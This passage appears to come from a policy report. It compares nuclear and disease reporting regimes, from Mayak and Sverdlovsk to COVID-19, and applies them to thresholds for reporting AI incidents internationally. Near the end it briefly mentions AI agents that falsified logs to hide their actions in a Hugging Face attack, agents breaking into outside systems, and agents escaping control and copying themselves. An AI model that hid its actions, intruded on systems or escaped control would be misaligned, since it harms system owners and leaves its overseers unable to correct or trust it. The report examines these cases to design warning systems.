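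Whether the Convention applies does not depend on an event's INES rating. The country where the event happened normally assigns the rating, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7. If the duty to warn had depended on a high rating, the warning could have come weeks late.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

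In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. ASN's *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* reported detections in at least 14 countries. *Ruthenium 106 in Europe* (2017), from the French radiation-safety institute IRSN, traced the cloud to an area between the Volga and the Urals and estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels, or a few grams of ruthenium.

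Later studies narrowed down the source. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) gathered 1,100 air measurements and concluded that the cloud probably came from a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, possibly Mayak, a large Russian state complex. It ruled out a crashed satellite and a release in Romania, where some readings were high.

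Researchers could not rule out a military accident until Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined an air filter from Vienna. The proportions of stable ruthenium isotopes (forms of the element that don't decay) depend on what kind of reactor produced them. The proportions on the filter matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, not fuel used to produce plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses this type of civilian fuel.

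No government took responsibility. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company that owns Mayak, said there had been no incident at any of its sites. Russia's weather service had by then reported ruthenium near Mayak at 986 times the usual level, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). The deputy director of a Russian nuclear safety institute objected that a leak at Mayak would have raised concentrations nearby to hundreds of thousands of times the usual level. Measurements at the site could have tested this. European regulators formally asked about taking some but "did not receive a positive answer", according to ENSREG's *2017*.

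The IAEA asked governments for their readings and collected about 400. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency said it could not locate the source "without factual reporting" from the state responsible. It shared the readings with governments in confidence, and the public learned more from the French institute than from the agency. Haverkamp complains in *Clarity, secrecy and fake news around ruthenium-106 measurements* that after a copy leaked, the agency would not confirm that it was genuine.

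Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Convention. The Convention covers reprocessing plants, and the cloud certainly crossed borders. But the levels that reached the rest of Europe posed no danger to health, so the release may not have been significant for another state's safety, which the duty to notify also requires. IRSN thought that people within several kilometres of the source might have needed protection, but if they lived in Russia, the danger to them did not trigger that duty.

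### The Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near a missile test site at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, but took the report offline that evening, according to a timeline by Krzyzaniak (2019).

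Two days later, the two Russian radiation-monitoring stations nearest the accident stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. Three more stopped on 13 August, leaving two of the seven in Russia working. Officials blamed network problems. By 20 August two of the five had resumed and were sending the missing readings, and the head of the CTBTO praised Russia's "excellent cooperation", although both were in eastern Russia, thousands of kilometres from the explosion. William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, called the timing of the outages "at least an odd coincidence", according to the Stimson Center.

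Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that sending the data was voluntary. A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that he was right, partly because the test-ban treaty is not in force. A monitoring network is much less useful for exposing a cover-up if the suspected government can switch off the nearest detectors without breaking a rule.

*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that when the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia answered that the Convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. This reading is doubtful, since Article 1 covers any reactor and does not mention peaceful use. The US State Department later concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed, and the engine of such a missile is arguably a reactor.

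Russia could have made a better argument, that nobody had shown that dangerous radioactivity left the country. Norway found radioactive iodine near the border a week after the explosion, but its experts could not link the two. Norwegian stations detect radioactive iodine about six to eight times a year. On 26 August, the Russian weather service reported that it had found four radioactive isotopes, which outside experts took as evidence of a reactor. As in 2017, a Russian technical agency had published measurements that undermined the official account.

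### Kyshtym and the CIA

Mayak had already been the site of one of the worst nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union kept secret for almost 32 years. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste overheated and exploded after its cooling system failed. Fallout settled on about 20,000 square kilometres where 270,000 people lived, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The authorities emptied and demolished more than 20 villages without announcing why. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym and now has an INES rating of 6.

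Zhores Medvedev, an émigré Soviet scientist, described the disaster publicly in 1976, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had known about it long before. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA had a clear picture by 1960 from informants and spy photographs. The Portal argues that the agency kept quiet partly to protect the American nuclear industry. In 1977, the citizens' group Critical Mass obtained some of the files under the Freedom of Information Act and accused the agency of almost 20 years of secrecy, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported.

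The CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) supports part of this charge. It advised the director not to release an unclassified account, because Americans were arguing about nuclear safety and waste storage and the agency could "get caught in the middle". But the memo also casts doubt on how well the agency understood the accident. It dismissed the actual cause, an explosion in a waste store, as "a scientifically incredible event".

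Scientists at American government laboratories doubted Medvedev too. Soviet files later showed that he was much closer to the truth, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). The United States stored similar waste at its Hanford site, so its engineers had a practical reason to know that a neglected tank could explode. If the CIA had published its evidence in 1960, outside experts might have worked out the cause and corrected the agency's mistake.

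The Soviet Union first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The Convention would probably not have forced an earlier admission, because the known fallout landed inside the Soviet Union and the Convention does not require a foreign intelligence service to report another country's accident.

### What the duty changed

The Convention has made it much easier for a willing government to warn others, because officials know whom to call and what to include, and the IAEA has to pass the warning on. It is harder to show that the Convention has made any government report an accident it wanted to hide. Russia admitted nothing in 2017 and denied in 2019 that the treaty applied, but both events were probably too small to trigger the duty, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do after another Chernobyl. Fukushima,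 the only later accident of that size, is also weak evidence, because it happened in a country with a free press and in front of television cameras.

Radioactivity made the treaty easier to accept because governments had little prospect of hiding a large release. The Soviet government hid the Kyshtym accident for decades but Chernobyl for less than three days, in large part because radioactivity from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden. If neighbours will detect an accident within days, a promise to report it gives up little secrecy. Neighbours can also check the report against their own instruments, so they don't have to trust the sender. Because the harm travels through air and water, negotiators could base the duty to report on a release that crosses a border, without asking states to reveal how their reactors or weapons work.

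Governments could measure fallout long before 1986, though, and still settled for guidelines until Chernobyl contaminated food across Europe. In the ruthenium case, Russia denied an accident even after foreign scientists had traced it to a region and probably to a single plant, and it faced few consequences for doing so. A dangerous result in an AI laboratory may leave no trace abroad. So even if an AI crisis produced a treaty as quickly as Chernobyl did, the governments that joined would be promising to reveal incidents they could otherwise expect to keep secret.

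## Disease outbreaks, biological weapons accidents and reporting to the World Health Organization

A government can hide a leak of germs more easily than a leak of radioactivity, because it can blame the outbreak on nature. The Soviet government did this in 1979, after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory, and kept to the story for years. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspectors who could expose such a lie. The rules on ordinary outbreaks are much stricter. Since 2007, governments have had to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about any potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

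### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by inhaling its spores.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. American agencies believed that spores had leaked from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city. If they were right, the Soviet government was hiding both an accident and a sign that it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

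The authorities acted as if contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. They put up posters warning people about uninspected meat and burned it at checkpoints on the roads into the city. But fire brigades also washed buildings and trees in the worst-hit district, which is hard to explain if meat was the cause.

In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States. They reported 64 deaths among 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

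Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, had to manage without the hospital's main records. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated these. They relied instead on:

- a government list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that the state could compensate their families;
- interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead;
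- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims;
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies;
- hospital lists, and full case histories for five survivors.

From these they identified 77 patients, 11 of whom survived. They mapped where the patients had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the city limit. Another three lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

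Five of the apparent exceptions helped to date the leak. These patients neither lived nor worked in the strip, but they had attended reserve classes at an army base there, which began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so for the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after the classes began.

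Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped into the air from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. They estimated that the escaped spores probably weighed less than a gram in total, and perhaps only a few milligrams. Some of their evidence came from relatives' memories of events 13 years earlier, but contaminated meat would not have made people ill in a line that followed the wind. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had also reported autopsies showing that the victims had inhaled the spores.

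The investigators could not establish what caused the release. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it before the machines ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the leak to a miscommunication about the filter. The death toll is also uncertain, and witnesses have put it at about 105.

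The weather records came from an archive in Colorado, so American scientists could probably have used them much earlier. But the records were of little use without the victims' addresses, which only the Soviet government could easily have supplied.

### A treaty without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could pursue its suspicions either by consulting the Soviet Union directly (Article V) or by complaining to the UN Security Council and asking for an investigation (Article VI). The Soviet Union could veto anything the Council proposed.

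The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still has no organisation to implement it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit does mainly administrative work. In 2022 governments agreed to increase its staff from three people to four.

In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion. The declarations cover each country's main biological laboratories, programmes for defence against biological weapons, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons work. They are voluntary in practice, because a government faces no penalty for failing to send one.

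In 2024, 113 parties sent declarations, a record at the time. By 12 September 2025, 108 declarations had arrived for that year. The support unit's chief told delegates that 35 parties had never sent one, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). About 65 per cent of the governments that had sent declarations in 2025 let only other governments read them.

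Few governments seem to read each other's declarations closely. The support unit surveyed about 60 people at a workshop for national officials who handle the Convention. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' declarations, and 29 per cent never did. The survey was small and may not represent all parties, but its respondents were the officials most likely to read the declarations. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also describe concerns that the declarations are incomplete or inaccurate.

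The support unit's chief said that governments had not designed the declarations to assess compliance with the treaty. The declarations would also come far too late to serve as a warning. Each is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so under today's system a government could have waited until April 1980 to declare a leak that happened in April 1979. By then, most of the people who needed treatment would have recovered or died.

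Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A working group has been trying again to strengthen the Convention since 2023. Both the working group and the parties' annual meeting decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In December 2025 the annual meeting was unable to adopt a programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings.

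By August 2026 the working group had provisionally agreed on about 90 per cent of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States had questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it agrees on a report, governments must still approve the recommendations at a conference in 2027.

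### SARS and the duty to report

The WHO had binding rules on natural outbreaks long before 2007, but by the 1980s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, those rules did not require China to report it.

Secrecy slowed the warning even inside China. Under the rules of the time, an infectious disease outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. In January 2003 a team of experts sent a "top secret" report on the disease to the provincial health bureau. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, nobody authorised to open it was available for three days.

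In February the WHO heard rumours of the outbreak and asked the Chinese government about them. China then reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more SARS cases than the government admitted. The government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the capital's official count from 37 cases to 339. The disease infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774 of them before health workers contained it in July.

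Governments had been discussing new rules since 1995, and SARS made the problem urgent. In May 2005 they adopted the International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007.

### How the Health Regulations work

The Regulations don't depend on a fixed list of diseases, so they also cover outbreaks of something nobody has seen before. Annex 2 asks four questions about an event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
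2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two questions. It must always report certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

If ten people in one town die of a fever that doctors can't identify, Annex 2 requires the government to report the deaths because they are serious and unusual, even if there is no sign of the disease abroad. The nuclear convention is narrower because it applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border. A test like Annex 2 for AI incidents could cover dangers that negotiators had not foreseen.

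Under the fourth question, if a government expects other countries to close their borders, that counts towards its duty to report, but it also gives the government a strong reason to hide the outbreak.

National officials have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report of an event, and the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. About three days can therefore lawfully pass between national officials receiving the report and the WHO being notified. The total delay can be much longer if a local hospital or mayor doesn't tell national officials about the event.

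The WHO can use newspaper stories, messages from doctors or information from other governments without waiting for an official notification. Before acting on an unofficial report, it must consult the government concerned and ask it to verify the facts. That government must give an initial reply and whatever public health information it has within 24 hours. If the government turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the danger, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough.

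Governments must also report disease risks from abroad, which the nuclear convention does not require for nuclear accidents. If a traveller arrives in France from Brazil with a disease that could spread internationally, France must tell the WHO within 24 hours of learning of the risk.

The Regulations greatly reduce a government's chance of keeping an outbreak secret, but they don't ensure that the WHO will hear the truth. They require governments to provide information about unusual events whatever their origin, so they can cover a laboratory leak. If they had applied in 1979, the deaths in Sverdlovsk would have been serious and unusual enough to report. The WHO could have asked the Soviet government to verify the rumours, but the Soviet government could still have answered that the cause was bad meat.

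The WHO could not have sent investigators without permission. The Regulations also set no penalty for a government that lies, reports late or ignores a request. Governments can try to settle a dispute by negotiation or through the WHO's director-general, but nobody can force them into arbitration unless they have accepted it.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices soon leaked online. On 31 December the commission published a statement describing 27 cases, seven of them severe. Because this was a cluster of severe illness with no known cause, the answer to each of the first two questions in Annex 2 appears to have been yes, so China should probably have notified the WHO by then or very soon afterwards.

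The WHO learned of the cluster from the internet instead. On 1 January 2020 it asked China to verify the reports. China provided information on 3 January, about a day later than the Regulations required. The WHO mentioned the outbreak on social media the next day and published a fuller notice on 5 January.

The right to use unofficial reports worked fairly well, since the WHO knew about the outbreak within a day or so of the first leak. The WHO took much longer to find out how dangerous the disease was. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about it. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus's genome several days before a Chinese scientist's team published it on 11 January. China didn't confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

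The WHO still depended on China for information. Recordings of internal meetings, which the Associated Press obtained in 2020, show officials complaining about how little they were getting. One said China was giving the WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. In public, the WHO praised China's openness. It had no power to demand more information, so it may have praised China partly to keep its cooperation. But the praise also made the available information seem more complete than it was.

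Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led an independent panel that examined the response. Their report of May 2021 found that doctors in Wuhan quickly noticed the unusual cases, but that the formal procedures for notification and for declaring an emergency were much too slow. The panel thought the WHO could have declared an international emergency when its expert committee first met on 22 January, but the WHO did not do so until 30 January.

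The panel also thought the WHO could have told governments to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. This would sometimes cause false alarms, but waiting for proof gives the virus more time to spread. Governments could likewise assume that an AI agent that has escaped onto outside computers may have copied itself, until its developer can show that it hasn't.

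An earlier warning would not have been enough by itself. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments did little even after the WHO declared an emergency. Some acted only when their hospitals began to fill.

The WHO says it alerted the world through official channels and social media by 11 January, the day China reported its first death, according to The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026). The US health department accuses the WHO of making the world lose "critical weeks" and of praising China despite evidence that it had suppressed information, according to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*. The panel's findings support the charge of delay, but they also suggest that the rules were partly at fault because they made the WHO so dependent on governments.

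The panel recommended letting the WHO publish information about possible pandemics without a government's approval and send investigators to any country at short notice. These powers might have made a difference in January 2020. But every government would have to accept the risk of unwelcome inspections and announcements, which is much harder than agreeing that China should have been more open.

### How South Africa paid for reporting Omicron

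In November 2021, South African scientists, who had an unusually good network for sequencing virus genomes, found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November, as the International Health Regulations require, and told the public the next day. The WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries within hours of the public announcement of the new variant. The European Union and many other governments quickly imposed restrictions too. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November, although the WHO had cautioned against hasty travel restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for its skill in detecting new variants.

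The bans may have slowed the variant's arrival in some places and given governments a little time to prepare. But they didn't cover every country the variant had reached. Belgium confirmed a case on 26 November, but the American ban did not include Belgium. Dutch researchers later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had told the WHO about it. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading rapidly among Americans.

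The Regulations did little to protect South Africa. Countries may restrict travel more than the WHO advises, but they must have scientific grounds and explain their reasons to the WHO within 48 hours if the restrictions significantly disrupt travel. Governments face no penalty for breaking these rules, and a country that suffers because it reported honestly has no right to compensation.

A country with poor laboratories might not have noticed Omicron for weeks, and its airlines would have kept flying. In the earlier model of a government's choice, travel bans add to the harm a government expects from reporting an outbreak, but not to the harm it expects from hiding one. They also discourage governments from looking for outbreaks. If other countries banned American AI products whenever the United States reported an incident, American officials would have similar reasons not to report and perhaps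 not to test thoroughly.

Countries that receive a warning sometimes need to restrict travel, so promising never to do so would be reckless. They could still help the country that sent it by basing restrictions on where they find the danger rather than on who reported it, and by lifting them as soon as they stop being useful. Money would also help, since South Africa's tourism industry lost visitors at the start of its summer season.

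### The 2024 amendments and the American departure

WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the existing international health emergency. Each country must name a national authority to oversee its compliance. A new committee helps governments carry out the rules, but it can't punish them. The amendments did not give the WHO the power to enter a country without permission, or give countries that report honestly a right to compensation.

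The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the amendments could interfere with the country's right to set its own health policy, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). They also said the amendments did too little to protect the WHO from political influence and censorship, especially by China. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, replied that the amendments were clear about national sovereignty and that the WHO could not order lockdowns.

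These two American objections are hard to resolve together. To resist pressure from China, the WHO would probably need more power to investigate and publish without a government's consent. But it would have the same power over the United States, which would strengthen the American complaint about sovereignty.

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The country had historically provided up to a quarter of the organisation's funding, WIBC reports. The State Department refused to make any further payments before the withdrawal, although the WHO expected the US to settle its debts, according to Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026).

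It is less clear whether the United States is still bound by the older Regulations. When the United States rejected the amendments, the State Department said they would otherwise bind the country even though Trump had already decided to leave the WHO. That implies leaving does not automatically end a country's duties under the Regulations. In practice, nobody can penalise the United States for failing to report an outbreak, just as nobody could penalise China.

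The Trump administration says it will work directly with other countries on disease surveillance, and by the end of 2025 it had signed health agreements with dozens of them. These agreements may bring useful warnings, perhaps faster than the WHO could. But the next dangerous outbreak could begin in a country that has no such agreement, or whose government distrusts the United States and would share more with an international body.

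The disagreement has since spread beyond the WHO. In October 2026 the UN adopted a declaration on pandemics, with 153 countries in favor and the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). An international system for AI warnings would need the United States more than the WHO does, because the warnings would often have to come from the American government.

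## Which AI events should be reported abroad, and what a report should say

The nuclear convention applies when dangerous radioactivity may cross a border, and the health regulations apply when an outbreak meets two of four conditions. Governments have no comparable threshold for AI. According to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a notification system with China for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The threshold was still unclear on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

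The most detailed proposal, from April 2026, is a set of eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Gomez and Machado summarise the questions in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain how they chose the questions and tried them on real cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

### The April 2026 framework

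Gomez and colleagues drew on rules for reporting emergencies in fields such as public health, nuclear safety, aviation and finance, and on the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They listed 27 features that these rules use to sort incidents. They kept those that appeared in several sets of rules and that officials could realistically assess, and turned them into eight questions.

An official who works through the questions reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means that other countries or developers need information or help. "Discard" means that no international action is necessary. The official asks, in order:

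1. Was an AI system a cause of the incident? If the evidence is weak, the official keeps the case open and investigates.
2. Does the law exclude the system, for example because it is military? The framework itself excludes nothing.
3. Has the system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has somebody taken the weights of a dangerous model, or is the developer unsure that it can still correct or stop the system? Any of these means "escalate", even without proof of harm.
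4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, the official adds up their harm. "Recent" means within about 30 days for a technical cause such as the same model, 60 days for a similar pattern of use, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or does containing it require action abroad? If so, escalate.
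7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen in other systems? If so, send an alert.

Officials will often have to rate an incident before they know whether the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues propose that they assume the worst that the first evidence allows, and lower the rating later if the facts permit. They score permanence from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). If thieves have copied a model's weights and the developer can't get control of the copy, the score for control is 1 on the first day, even if nobody has been hurt.

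Five of the ten test cases ended as "escalate", including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and a wave of sexualised deepfakes from xAI's Grok, which produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak. Two ended as alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes, and the company secured it within hours. Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three, among them an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had shown AI was involved. If an AI system had helped to make the ricin, the case would have gone straight to "escalate".

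These tests show that people can apply the questions, but the designers applied them themselves, so it's unclear whether officials in Washington and Beijing would reach the same answers. The designers' own answers are not entirely consistent. They rated a case about Israeli military targeting the most severe of the ten but discarded it as out of scope, although their framework excludes no field. They also give two explanations of why the deepfakes qualified. One is that the combined harm was severe enough, and the other is that no single kind of harm reached level 4 and the spread across borders was the deciding factor.

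Question 5 also seems too broad. In the full version of the framework, a severe accident that stays within one country is reported abroad because of its severity alone, even though Gomez and colleagues want international action only where a national response is not enough.

### Triggers for a US–China channel

Three specialists interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested simpler triggers for the planned US–China channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested using it when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson described two groups of incidents: accidents or unexpected behaviour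 during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. She thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

The choice of trigger affects when a warning arrives. Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's network on Monday, forcing the hospital to close on Thursday. Triolo's trigger would require a warning on Monday, when the hospital could still disconnect its machines. Chan's would require one on Thursday. Sisson's would apply on Monday if the agent was part of a research project, but it could also cover thousands of odd results that never leave a laboratory. None of the three clearly applies to a capability warning.

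### Why neither proven nor possible harm works

A developer can usually see what its system did but not what happened afterwards. If thieves take a model's weights, the developer may learn of the theft within hours but never find out who used the model or whom they hurt. Under SB 53, a theft of weights becomes reportable only once it results in death or injury. By then, the time when a warning would have helped other countries most has passed.

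Bessent's wording, incidents that "could" threaten national security, is too broad, because a cautious official could apply it to almost anything. OpenAI alone has contacted more than 100 organisations. If a foreign office received a notice about every such case from every developer, its officials would soon stop reading the notices closely.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice 1,000 strange events a year, ten of which endanger other countries, and the receiving office can investigate 100. If governments report all 1,000 and the office can't tell which are dangerous, it will investigate about one of the ten. If governments report only cases in which a system entered somebody else's computers or escaped its developer's control, the office might receive 80 reports that include eight of the ten, and it could investigate them all. It would then miss two dangerous events instead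 of about nine. A skilled office could do better than chance with all 1,000 reports, but it would need more detail than a hurried first notice contains.

The best threshold is therefore probably a set of facts that a developer can check within hours. EU rules for banks offer a model. They classify computer failures by criteria such as whether the failure affected more than 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours or reached two member states. For an AI agent, the equivalents could be whether it entered an outside system without permission, is still running or may have copied itself, and whether the flaw it used is still open.

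Some harms don't begin with a single event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Those users live in many countries, so a rule that governments report any cross-border harm would require a report every day. They propose that governments report abnormal rises instead, although nobody has agreed what level is normal. Banks treat fraud in a similar way, tolerating a certain level and investigating when losses exceed it.

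Governments could also use two thresholds. A home government would tell an affected state about any unauthorised entry into that state's systems, and would tell all countries only if the danger might spread. Less serious events could go through a voluntary channel, which Wei and Heim discuss alongside mandatory thresholds.

### The health test applied to three AI cases

The following illustration rewords the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations for AI and keeps the rule that two "yes" answers require a notification:

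1. Is the impact on people or important computer systems serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Has it affected another country, or is there a significant risk that it will?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict the AI system or its developer's products?

The third case in the table is a capability warning. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves this level for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

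| | Medicare break-in | Hugging Face attack | GPT-6 Astra's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | No | Arguably | Not yet |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on another country? | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Risk of restrictions? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notify? | Yes | Probably | Depends on who answers |

The test works well for the Medicare break-in. The harm was minor, but the event was unusual and affected another country. If OpenAI had told the US government on 12 August, and the health deadlines had applied, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email.

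The Hugging Face attack probably qualifies too, although the company is based in the United States. Developers in many countries download models from its platform, so the effects of tampering there could have spread abroad. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing, which makes the event more alarming and more unusual. The test would have required a notification even before anyone knew whose agents they were, but OpenAI arguably had nothing to report under California's law.

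But the test would also catch trivial events. Suppose an American AI agent uses a password that a hobbyist in Portugal has accidentally published, reads one page of his website and leaves. The behaviour is unexpected and affects another country, so the United States would have to report it. Agents work across the internet, so what they do will very often affect another country.

The question about unusual events has a worse flaw, because its answer changes as incidents become common. The hundredth break-in like the Medicare one would no longer be unusual. If the harm was again minor, only one answer would clearly be yes, and the duty to notify would lapse just as the problem was growing. For AI incidents, it would be better to ask whether the agent entered a system without permission and whether other systems have the same vulnerability.

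The April 2026 framework might have worked less well for the Medicare break-in. The break-in did little harm on its own, so it would probably have ended as an alert at most. It happened 23 days before the Hugging Face attack began, so an official who saw a common cause could have assessed the two together. But OpenAI didn't discover the break-in until weeks after the attack. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for reopening a time window when someone discovers an incident late.

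### A threshold for capability warnings

The health test works least well on GPT-6 Astra, because officials could apply it honestly and reach opposite conclusions. Nothing had happened, so an official who wanted to stay silent could say that there was no impact and no effect abroad, while one who wanted to warn others could say that a model of this kind might soon threaten hospitals everywhere.

The health regulations avoid this argument for a few diseases, such as smallpox, which governments must always report. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea for question 3 of their framework, but they apply it only to events in actual use. The home government would have to escalate if a customer got expert-level help with a nerve agent, but not if the developer's own testers got the same help the week before release. Other countries would gain more from hearing about the test, because they would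 have more time to prepare.

A list of test results that governments must always report could use the danger levels that companies already publish. OpenAI's Critical level is convenient because the company has defined it in advance and tests its models against it. A government wouldn't need to invent a scale, and it could hardly call a result unimportant when the developer had called it critical.

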